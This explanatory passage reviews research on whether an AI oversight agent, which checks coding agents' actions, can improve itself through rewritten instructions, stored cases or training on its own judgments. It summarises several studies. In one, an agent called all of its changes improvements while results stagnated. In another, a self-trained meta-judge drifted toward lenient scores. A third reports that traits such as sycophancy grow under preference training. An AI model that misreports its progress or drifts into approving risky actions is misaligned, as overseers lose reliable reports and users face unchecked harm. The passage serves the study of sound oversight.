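Whatever rule the agent uses, its developers can measure the real gain by testing the first and latest versions of its instructions on held-out cases. Hu and Tang tested this method with 64 held-out cases. Across 151 runs with 16 selection cases, the loops' reported gains were too high by an average of 10.8 points. Testing on the held-out cases removed this bias and reduced the typical error of the estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop had used to choose its rewrites.

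An error of 5.7 points is still large compared with the average real gain in these runs, which was 6.2 points. A single check on 64 cases therefore often cannot show whether a run achieved any gain. Measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred cases. An oversight agent would need even more to measure how often it misses dangerous actions, because such actions are rare.

The 64 cases also lose their value if the agent keeps revising its instructions until they do well on those cases, because the cases then become another selection set and the winner's curse returns.

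### Gains that hide a loss

Even an accurate measurement of the overall gain can hide a new bias. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) reports an example in which an agent tried to improve a model that predicts how much land burns around the world. Its two best candidates nearly tied overall, at 0.6774 and 0.6767. But in one boreal region where forests do burn, the higher-scoring candidate lowered the model's score by 0.086, while the other lowered it by only 0.004. An agent choosing by overall score would have picked the candidate that did more harm in that region.

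In a separate process, a judge prevented this by looking at the results region by region and choosing the candidate with the slightly lower total. The judge ran on the same language model as the agent, so the better decision didn't require a more capable reviewer. Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as a single clean case and do not yet know how often such a process would change the outcome.

The month's agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a rewrite removes 40 false alarms on file edits but adds 10 misses in cases where the user had approved something similar earlier. Total errors fall from 138 to 108, so any rule based on accuracy would favour the rewrite. But if a miss is fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm, the new misses do as much harm as 150 false alarms, far more than the 40 removed. An acceptance test should therefore weight each kind of error by its harm and check each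 important group of actions separately. Each group needs enough labels of its own, as in the earlier audit calculations.

### Self-evaluation and outside evidence

All the acceptance rules above assume that someone has labelled the test cases. An agent might instead decide for itself whether a change was an improvement. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, using an agent that repeatedly revised its own work. Success depended on how simulated users responded to each revision, and the researchers isolated the simulator so the agent could not reach or manipulate it.

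The experiments compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. In the first, the agent itself decided. In the second, a judge decided after reading the complete work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. In the third, the decision depended on how the simulated users responded.

The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles of the experiment, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. A rule that trusted the agent accepted every change, and later changes reduced the result by 19% from its best. The judge was more selective but not much more reliable. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

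A control task suggests that a better judge is not the answer. When the same judge could verify success by inspecting the work, it no longer mistook failed changes for progress. It struggled on the main task because the work did not show how users would respond. The study is a small pilot, so its percentages are rough. It also tested judgments about whether users will like something, which differ from judgments about whether an action is dangerous.

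An oversight agent's past cases probably include some it can judge from the record alone and some it can't. If a user asked a coding agent to delete one branch and it deleted another, the record shows the mistake, and the oversight agent could reasonably test new instructions on such cases by itself. But the record may not show whether a command damaged a database, or whether a user meant an earlier approval to cover a new action. If the oversight agent scored its own rewritten instructions on those cases, it could repeat the error it was trying to correct.

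Park and Choi also tried telling the agent only whether each change had passed, not the measured results. The final work was almost as good, averaging 110.0 compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the results. If that holds more widely, developers could hide the labels for a held-out test from an oversight agent and tell it only whether its new instructions passed. The agent would find it harder to tailor its instructions to the test cases, although it could still learn something about them from a long series of passes and failures.

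## Experiments in which agents learn from stored cases

An agent can learn by storing individual cases and looking them up when a similar one arrives, instead of rewriting its instructions. AgentTrust, the action checker described earlier, does this by keeping its verdicts as precedents. Most experiments on this kind of memory use agents that carry out tasks, such as shopping on a website, and then find out whether they succeeded. An oversight agent often never finds out whether its decisions were right, so these experiments mostly test memory under better conditions than an overseer would have.

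### How memory works

An agent with memory usually repeats the same cycle:

1. It converts the description of a new case into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar descriptions get similar numbers.
2. It retrieves the few stored cases whose embeddings are closest to the new one.
3. It reads those cases alongside the new one and acts.
4. It stores the new case, what it did and the outcome, if it learns the outcome.

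A common measure of closeness for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The agent can store raw records or rules that it infers from them. A raw record might show that a user asked for one branch to be deleted, the coding agent tried to delete another, and the overseer blocked the attempt. An inferred rule might be "compare the branch name with the user's request before approving a deletion". The rule is shorter and easier to apply, but it may be wrong or too broad.

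### How early luck creates a bias

In the simplest form of memory, all earlier cases stay in the conversation. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form in a hiring game adapted from psychology. The model plays a hiring consultant in a fictional town. In each of 40 rounds, it is shown a job opening and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It chooses one and is immediately told whether the hire succeeded. The model is not told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

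The jobs fall into four classes, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as typical examples. To measure segregation, let $p_{g,j}$ be the share of group $g$'s hires that went to job class $j$. The stratification index is

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g} H(p_g), \qquad H(p_g) = -\sum_{j} p_{g,j}\log_2 p_{g,j},$$

averaged over many runs of the game. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if each group works equally in just two classes, and 2 if each group works in only one. Random hiring gives about 0.25, because a group gets only about ten jobs in a run and these rarely divide evenly.

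People who played the game scored 0.84, which is far more segregation than chance would produce, and the leading models averaged 1.39. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it didn't reason first, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. A consultant would score about 1.83 by putting 39 of every 40 members of a group into the same class of job. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors, even though they usually do better on standard tests of social bias.

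These biases probably came from what happened in the first few rounds rather than from the models' training data, because the pairing of groups with jobs varied widely between runs. A model might make Tufas the doctors in one run and the janitors in the next.

Suppose a model hires a Tufa for the first medical job and keeps hiring Tufas for medical jobs until one fails. About ten of the 40 openings are medical, and the chance that all ten hires succeed is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. In more than a third of runs, the model would give every medical job to a Tufa and get no evidence that the other groups were just as good. Any pattern of hiring succeeds 90% of the time on average, so an agent that reviewed only its success rate would not detect this bias.

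### Which interventions reduced the segregation

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to make the models explore more. Asking the models to reason before each choice helped slightly, but the effect was often not statistically significant. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, significantly reduced segregation in only one of the four models tested.

Lowering every applicant's chance of success to 10% had a larger effect, since a model whose choices keep failing has a reason to try someone else. Llama 4 Maverick then scored 0.31 when it reasoned first, but 1.23 when it did not. GPT-4o did well at 10%, but its score rose to between 0.60 and 0.82 when the researchers gave each job a more realistic success rate.

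More information about the applicants also helped. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair color and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The extra details apparently gave the models other ways to explain successes and failures, and the models relied more on details that seemed relevant.

The most effective intervention changed the reward. The model earned a bonus of

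$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

for each hire, where $n$ was the number of people from the same group it had already hired for that class of job. The first hire from a group earned a full extra point and the second earned half a point, so trying a new group paid better than repeating an earlier success. Almost every model then segregated less than random hiring would, though Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased. Telling models to be fair, or that the town valued diversity, worked much less reliably. The bonus has a cost when groups really do differ, because it then rewards some choices that are more likely to fail.

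An oversight agent could approve actions from every source and learn about all of them, because it does not have to pick one action out of four. But it faces a similar choice when it can examine only some actions closely, or when it blocks a source from then on because of one early incident. The closest equivalent of the bonus would be to reward the agent for checking sources it has rarely examined.

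### Lessons from a chance failure

A model in the hiring game could see every past outcome. When an agent writes a lesson instead, it can turn a single unlucky outcome into general advice. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 synthetic worlds, each with a routine task and two tools that could do it. A log showed how often each tool had worked. In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240.

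In the main condition, an agent had sensibly chosen the better tool, which then failed because of a temporary error. A model read an account of this run and wrote a lesson, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. In a new session, the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It could see the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson.

One more failure hardly changes the evidence. In the sample world, it would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%. Yet across eleven models, agents given a lesson written after the failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. The rate was only 0.4% with either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success. All three groups saw the same log and knew about the failure, so the lesson caused the difference.

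Some of those choices were defensible, because in half the worlds a model could reasonably suspect that the failed tool was still broken. The lesson's effect in those worlds was about 18 percentage points. It was about 4 points in the other half, where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events.

Results also differed widely between models, which the average does not show. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of runs after reading the lesson, compared with 4.3% after the irrelevant note. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it in either case. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a failure in roughly one run out of eight was to be expected and did not make the choice wrong.

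Lucky successes harmed later choices much less than unlucky failures did. When the worse tool had happened to succeed, models chose it again in only 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% without it. The wording of the instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the writer had to work out why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something needed to change. After a lucky success, the log still contained reasons not to use the worse tool.

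Nakayashiki tested two remedies. The first added a note asking the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, which lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instructions after successes and failures and let the writer say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. Of the six models with a clear problem, the first remedy helped three and the second helped five. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The failures in these tests were all meaningless, so the remedies might make an agent slower to learn from a tool that has broken.

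An overseer that reviews its own decisions could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it rightly approves 1,000 actions that each have a 1% chance of doing harm, because blocking them all would be worse. About ten will do harm anyway. If the overseer reviews each of those ten to find out what went wrong, it may write ten lessons that lead it away from a sound policy.

### How errors spread through memory

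A wrong lesson or record can affect many later cases. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, all built mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and the third, which is the closest to an oversight agent, identified cyberattacks from network traffic.

The researchers found that when a stored case closely resembles the new one, an agent tends to copy what it did before. This helps if the stored action was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may repeat the error, store the result and copy that too. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four policies for adding cases to its memory.

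| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that an LLM judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases confirmed against the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every case made two of the agents worse than storing nothing. Filtering cases by an LLM judge's approval worked well enough for health records but not for driving. The first three results for attack detection are too close to distinguish with 1,200 test cases.

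To test whether stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's remembered actions with correct ones while keeping the same retrieved cases. The agent immediately did better. The gap between its performance with and without the corrections grew over time when it stored everything or relied on the LLM judge, but eventually disappeared when it stored only confirmed cases.

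An agent can also delete stored cases that have led to bad results. Using the true answers to guide deletion raised the attack detector's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the LLM judge guided deletion instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge led the agent to delete useful cases. A poor judge can therefore do more damage when it controls which cases are deleted than when it only controls which are added.

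### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a wrong rule may not remove the error if the agent has already acted on the rule. Suppose an oversight agent infers that a user who approved one forced overwrite has approved them all. It then approves dozens more, and each approval goes into its record. A developer later deletes the rule. When the agent next looks for patterns in its record, it finds those approvals and may infer the same rule again.

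Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their direct evidence for it is weak. They flagged a stored rule as harmful if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, rules inferred from records shaped by a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve both the old rule and the new one mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both look harmful. The researchers also do not report how many rules were in each group.

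The stronger evidence comes from comparing four kinds of memory. The first three stored raw records, inferred rules or both. The fourth, which Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence, stored only raw records. For each new task, the agent either used the most relevant records directly or turned them into one of three kinds of guidance, which it discarded after one use. It chose among these options based on what had worked for similar tasks.

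Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted held-out tasks. The table shows the percentage of these that each agent completed, averaged over three runs. All the tasks were text simulations of household chores, online shopping or science experiments.

| Model and tasks | Raw records | Inferred rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
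| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, science | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, household | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, shopping | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, science | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
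| Average | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Raw records usually worked better than inferred rules, and adding rules to the records usually made results worse. Temporary guidance did best overall, but not in every setting. On science tasks, Gemma scored 56.3% with both records and rules stored, and 54.1% with temporary guidance. On household tasks, it scored 98.0% with Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes notes about its failed attempts, and 97.3% with temporary guidance. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

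Agents with temporary guidance might have done well because they could choose how to use their records, rather than because they discarded the guidance after each task. To test this, Wang and colleagues had the same kind of agent keep its guidance for later tasks. On household tasks, Llama's success rate was 26.7% when it kept the guidance and 54.7% when it discarded it. Qwen's rates were much closer, at 92.7% and 96.0%. Discarding the guidance also gave better results in both shopping tests.

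Checking the rules before storing them did not completely solve the problem. A rule that seems sensible may still not suit the next task. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules, Qwen's success rate on shopping tasks with rule-based memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to the system with temporary guidance lowered that system's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

For an oversight agent, this favors storing what happened in each case and drawing a fresh conclusion when a new case arrives. Some errors would remain, because the raw record still contains the agent's past actions, including mistakes that earlier guidance caused, and the agent may learn from those mistakes again.

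### When more cases cannot correct a biased judge

An agent that cannot see true outcomes might ask an LLM judge to decide which rules have worked. Even if the judge makes only random errors, there is a limit beyond which more cases make the wrong decision more certain instead of averaging the errors out.

Suppose an agent deletes a rule when fewer than half of the runs that use it succeed. The true success rate is $p$. The judge wrongly passes a share $\alpha$ of failed runs and wrongly fails a share $\varphi$ of successful ones. As the number of runs grows, the success rate according to the judge approaches

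$$(1-\varphi)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p).$$

If the rule really succeeds 40% of the time and the judge fails 10% of successful runs, this rate is above 50% whenever

$$\alpha > \frac{0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.4}{0.6} \approx 23\%.$$

With a judge that passes 40% of failed runs, the measured success rate would be 60%. After ten runs, there would still be about a 17% chance that the score fell below half and the agent deleted the bad rule. After 100 runs, the chance would be less than 2%. Since more verdicts from the same judge would make the correction less likely, the agent would need a better judge or some true outcomes.

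A judge's error rate is hard to measure. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports an LLM judge that passed 10% of failed attempts and failed 21% of successful ones. All four wrong passes came from repeated attempts at a single task, so they amounted to one mistake. If we count tasks instead of attempts, the true rate of wrong passes could be as high as about 37%. In the example above, this judge would protect the bad rule if that rate exceeded 31%.

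To show that a judge wrongly passes no more than 5% of failures, developers would need to test it on about 59 separate failed tasks and see no wrong passes. The same test for an oversight agent would need about 59 separate dangerous actions. If one action in fifty is dangerous, finding that many would take a random sample of about 2,950 actions.

A judge with a low average error rate can still keep a bad rule in place if it shares the agent's mistaken belief, as the biased reviewer did in the earlier two-source example.

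### Studies in which memory helped

Several systems have improved through memory, usually because they did more than store cases. In *Remember Me, Refine Me*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that saved lessons from successful attempts in its memory. After a failure, it could write a lesson and try again up to three times, but it stored the lesson only if a new attempt succeeded. It also deleted lessons that it had used often without much success.

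On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, this raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B from 15.0% to 24.7%. A fixed memory built from earlier training tasks raised it only to 17.1%, so most of the gain came from continuing to update the memory. Two other memory systems did worse than no memory on the same test.

In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each task several times and compare the attempts before writing a lesson. The comparison helps distinguish a bad plan from a good plan that failed by chance. A judge also looked for attempts that succeeded for the wrong reasons. The agent then compared the new lesson with similar ones in its memory, merged duplicates and recorded when each piece of conflicting advice applied.

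With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 64.2% to 72.9% on web tasks and from 81.5% to 88.5% on software repairs. A simpler version that kept adding lessons without merging them improved at first but eventually did worse than an agent with no memory. The results are encouraging for agents without outcome labels, because on the software repairs the judge estimated success from the record of the attempt. Such records often include test results, though, so the judge probably had better evidence than an overseer would have about a command that never ran.

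The method has the same gap as the selective version of Learning While Evaluating, because the agent learns nothing when every attempt at a task seems successful. So it would miss a bias that recurs on every attempt if the judge had the same bias.

*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes a tool that tests advice before storing it. The tool saves problems from a developer's coding sessions, each with a script that checks whether a later attempt has solved it. When the developer keeps making the same correction, the tool writes new advice and has the coding agent attempt the saved problems several times with and without it. The tool keeps the advice only if it improves results overall and doesn't make them noticeably worse on any single problem.

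In a small software project with its own conventions, the stored advice raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on new problems by 55 percentage points. Results hardly changed on a comparison set with no conventions to learn. The gain depended on how much the agent needed correcting. In one run, the advice raised Haiku's success rate by 67 points, but the same advice raised the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 by only about 6 points. In a real project where the developer rarely corrected the agent, the tool found nothing to learn.

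The tool also kept none of the 25 useless or harmful suggestions that Giampieri planted. This was a weak test and does not show that the tool can recognise harmful advice. The agent never opened many of the suggestions, and the tool tried the harmful ones that did load mainly on problems the agent already failed.

### What an oversight agent lacks

An overseer can copy some of these methods by merging overlapping lessons, deciding old cases again with and without a new rule, and keeping raw records so that a person can trace where a rule came from. It still needs labels to know whether the new verdicts are better.

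Without such feedback, repeated revision can gradually erase useful knowledge. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) tested a model that rewrote guides for thirty rounds with no information about results. On a sample of 20 tasks, the loss rate was 49.5 percentage points higher for content the model would not have written by itself than for other content. Checks with two other judges gave differences of 52.5 and 40.7 points. An overseer that kept rewriting its own memory might therefore lose the facts it most needed to store, such as a company's unusual rule about who may change a database.

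Even with true outcomes, an overseer would need a rule for deleting precedents that doesn't rely only on low success rates. Suppose one forced overwrite in ten is dangerous, and a stored precedent leads the agent to approve them all. The precedent gives the right verdict 90% of the time, so a rule based on success rates would keep it. But if a miss is fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm, the agent should block these overwrites, because their 10% chance of danger is above the 6% threshold calculated earlier. A wrong precedent for blocking could also survive, because a blocked action has no outcome that would reveal the mistake.

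## Experiments in which models are trained on their own judgments

Agents that learn through instructions or memory store their lessons as text, so a developer can open the file, find a rule about forced overwrites and delete it. Training instead changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. No single weight holds the rule, so developers cannot simply read it or delete it on its own. They can restore an earlier version of the weights, but then they lose everything else the agent has learned since.

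Reading the training data may not reveal what a model learned from it. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier findings: that training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model misbehave much more broadly, and that a model can pick up a belief from another model's text even when the text never mentions that belief.

Most of the experiments below use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from a reference version of itself. A model can mark pairs of its own answers, because the method works the same way whoever marks them.

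### Self-rewarding models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea using Llama 2 70B. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The model was then trained with DPO on pairs of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the gain, since LLM judges tend to favor long answers.

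The model also became a better judge, mostly before the self-rewarding began. At first it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs of answers. The researchers then had a model judge answers that people had already ranked, and used 1,630 of the judgments that matched the human rankings as training data. This raised agreement to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding raised it to 81.7%.

Training on judgments checked against human rankings added 13.6 points, and training with the model's own rewards added 3.0. The self-rewarding rounds trained the model on its answers, not on its judgments. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its judging still improved because it got better at following instructions in general.

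### Adding a meta-judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge itself. A single model, Llama 3 8B, plays three roles. As the actor it writes answers, as the judge it scores them, and as the meta-judge it compares the judge's judgments. A full round works as follows:

1. The actor writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. The judge scores each answer eleven times, giving written reasons and a mark out of 5. The answer's final score is the average.
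3. A high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one form a pair for training the actor. To discourage padding, the procedure chooses the shortest of the top answers and rejects the longest of the bottom ones.
4. For each prompt, the procedure finds the answer whose eleven scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it.
5. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and says which one applies the scoring rules more accurately.
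6. A formula like the one used for chess ratings turns these comparisons into a rating for each judgment. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a pair for training the judge.
7. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pairs, and the new model begins the next round.

If two judgments have ratings $\varepsilon_m$ and $\varepsilon_n$, the formula in step 6 takes the chance that the meta-judge prefers $m$ to be

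$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon_m}}{e^{\varepsilon_m} + e^{\varepsilon_n}}.$$

It also corrects for position. If the judgment listed first wins 70% of the comparisons, each win by a first-listed judgment counts as 0.3 and each win by a second-listed judgment counts as 0.7.

Step 4 has the same gap as the selective version of Learning While Evaluating. If the judge makes the same mistake about an answer all eleven times, its judgments of that answer don't vary, so it is unlikely to train on it.

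The researchers ran four rounds but trained the judge only in the first two. The table compares the results with ordinary self-rewarding, which had the same controls on length but no meta-judge. It gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The other columns show how often the judge agreed with GPT-4, either on a fixed set of pairs or on pairs the judge had made by picking the best and worst of seven answers. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

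| Round | Win rate: self | Win rate: meta | Fixed pairs: self | Fixed pairs: meta | Judge's own pairs: self | Judge's own pairs: meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 55.1% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 55.7% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 53.0% | 57.4% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

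The actor improved more with the meta-judge than without it, but the evidence that the judge did too is weak. There were only 170 fixed pairs, so each figure in those columns has a margin of error of about seven points, which is larger than any difference there between the two methods. On the judge's own pairs, meta-rewarding was 6.7 points ahead after round 2, but the two methods were level after round 4. Agreement with human rankings rose at first but did not stay higher.

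### How the meta-judge became biased

After one round of training, the meta-judge began to prefer whichever judgment gave the higher score, which won 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, its measured preference for the one listed first rose from 48% to 88%, despite the correction for position.

As the judge trained on these comparisons, the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. It also began giving scores such as 4.75, although its instructions called for whole numbers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* names the position bias as an obstacle to further progress in round 3.

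The researchers corrected for position and length but not for a preference for high scores. An oversight agent that compared its own judgments of past actions could develop a similar preference. If it preferred the more lenient judgment nearly every time, each round of training would make it more willing to approve actions, whatever the evidence.

Developers could watch for this by counting how often the chosen judgment is the more lenient one. But as with counts of verdicts, they would need an audit sample to tell whether a lopsided count was a fault.

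### Judges trained against known answers

Later methods use more reliable signals for some tasks. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods worked poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of reasoning instead of whole answers. In Self-Rationalization, a 2024 method from Silva and colleagues, a judge writes several judgments of the same answer and trains on pairs of them. The chosen judgment in each pair can be the one a meta-judge prefers, the one that matches the majority, or the one that agrees with a known answer.

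Only the known answer adds outside information. An oversight agent could use its audit sample this way, choosing judgments that match the outcome label and rejecting those that don't. VERA also trains a judge on verified verdicts.

Even so, this method needs at least one correct judgment of each case. Suppose the agent gives the right verdict on a certain kind of command only 1% of the time. With eleven attempts per case, it would judge about 10% of such cases correctly at least once, so it would get few training pairs for the bias that most needs correcting. Someone else would have to write the correct judgments. The label also covers only the verdict, so training could reward a judgment that reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

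In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse results elsewhere. But an outside signal can be worse than the model's own judgments. When the meta-rewarding researchers used a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model to pick the actor's training pairs, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged for itself. They suggest the outside model favored long answers.

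### The generation-verification gap

Why should a model learn anything from its own judgments? Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that it can do so only if its judgments separate its good answers from its bad ones. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from model $f$, and $J(f[w_g])$ their average quality after model $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. The generation-verification gap is

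$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

In self-training, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and, when judging its own answers, passes 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the answers that pass are correct, compared with 60% of all its answers, so the gap is 15 points. If it passed 80% of the wrong ones too, the gap would be zero, and training on the passed answers would not teach it which answers were correct.

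Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models. On school maths problems, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring, but the smallest models usually did not. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, even though the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as giving it.

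On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap, even though checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. A model benefits from this only if it can do the checking. For Qwen2 72B, filtering raised accuracy from about 9% to 26%.

The gap also shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds when models of four sizes trained repeatedly on maths answers they had approved. The chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell too, so the models were producing less varied answers. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions.

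### When the answer is itself a verdict

For an oversight agent, the output to be improved is the judgment itself. If the agent blocked an action and now asks whether that verdict was right, it must decide again whether the action was harmful. With two possible verdicts and no new information, checking a verdict is about as hard as reaching it, so we should expect a small gap, as with trivia.

There are exceptions, such as the cases described earlier in which the record or a later outcome exposes the mistake. The agent may also have more time to reason. If its verdicts vary between attempts, it can learn to give the most common one every time.

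*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a form of self-training that does something similar. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. If training fits this reward exactly, using the current model as the reference, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)^2}{\sum_{y'} \pi_t(y')^2}.$$

If the agent gives a certain verdict 60% of the time, that share rises to 69% after one round of training, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether or not the verdict is right. Suppose that in 70 cases out of 100 the agent gives the right verdict 60% of the time, and in the other 30 it gives the wrong verdict 60% of the time. Over three rounds, its overall accuracy rises from 54% to about 69%, but its accuracy in those 30 cases falls from 40% to 4%.

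The agent has removed most of its random error but made its biases nearly permanent. Its accuracy can never pass 70%, and further rounds would change almost nothing. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a large, real improvement.

### Evidence that biases grow

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pride and Prejudice* that bias grew as models repeatedly revised their own work, even though the models' weights did not change. In one task, models translated sentences from Yoruba into English, criticised their translations and revised them. They kept a revision only if they scored it higher than the previous version.

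A human rater then scored samples of 50 translations on the same 25-point scale. GPT-4 had overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6. For Gemini, the figures were 9.6 and 17.6. The translations had not measurably improved, although an automatic measure showed they had become more fluent.

Overrating also grew when a model picked its favourite from a larger set of its own translations, as it would in self-rewarding. For Llama 2 7B, overrating rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32. Some of this increase is probably the winner's curse, because the translation a model scores highest is likely to be one it scored too high. But models also overrated another system's translations more after paraphrasing them, which suggests that they do prefer their own style.

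When Xu and colleagues gave the models outside feedback from a tool that had access to the correct translation, the translations improved steadily and the models overrated them much less. The feedback covered where the errors were and how serious they were, but not how to fix them.

*Bias Amplification* (2024) describes another experiment, in which researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 political articles divided equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning media. They then trained it for ten generations on text it had written, continuing each time from the latest version. Holistic AI's summary of the work reports that the model became more politically skewed with each generation, especially to the right. Three countermeasures failed to stop this, even when they controlled the general loss of quality that repeated training on synthetic text can cause.

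### Restarting from the original model

Roe and colleagues tested whether such growth is typical. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, contempt for humanity or superstitious optimism, and then trained each generation on text from the previous one. In their main imitation experiments, they trained every generation from the original model, so the trait could pass between generations only through the text.

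The traits usually held steady or faded. When the models learned from documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed growth, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. When they learned from chat answers, growth was also rare and often disappeared when the researchers repeated a run with a new random seed. Models whose traits grew often became incoherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

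Preference training gave a different result. Each cycle used the latest model's answers as the chosen responses and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. When training continued from the latest model, traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the text often stayed fairly coherent. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits grew in only one configuration, and they stopped growing there after the second cycle.

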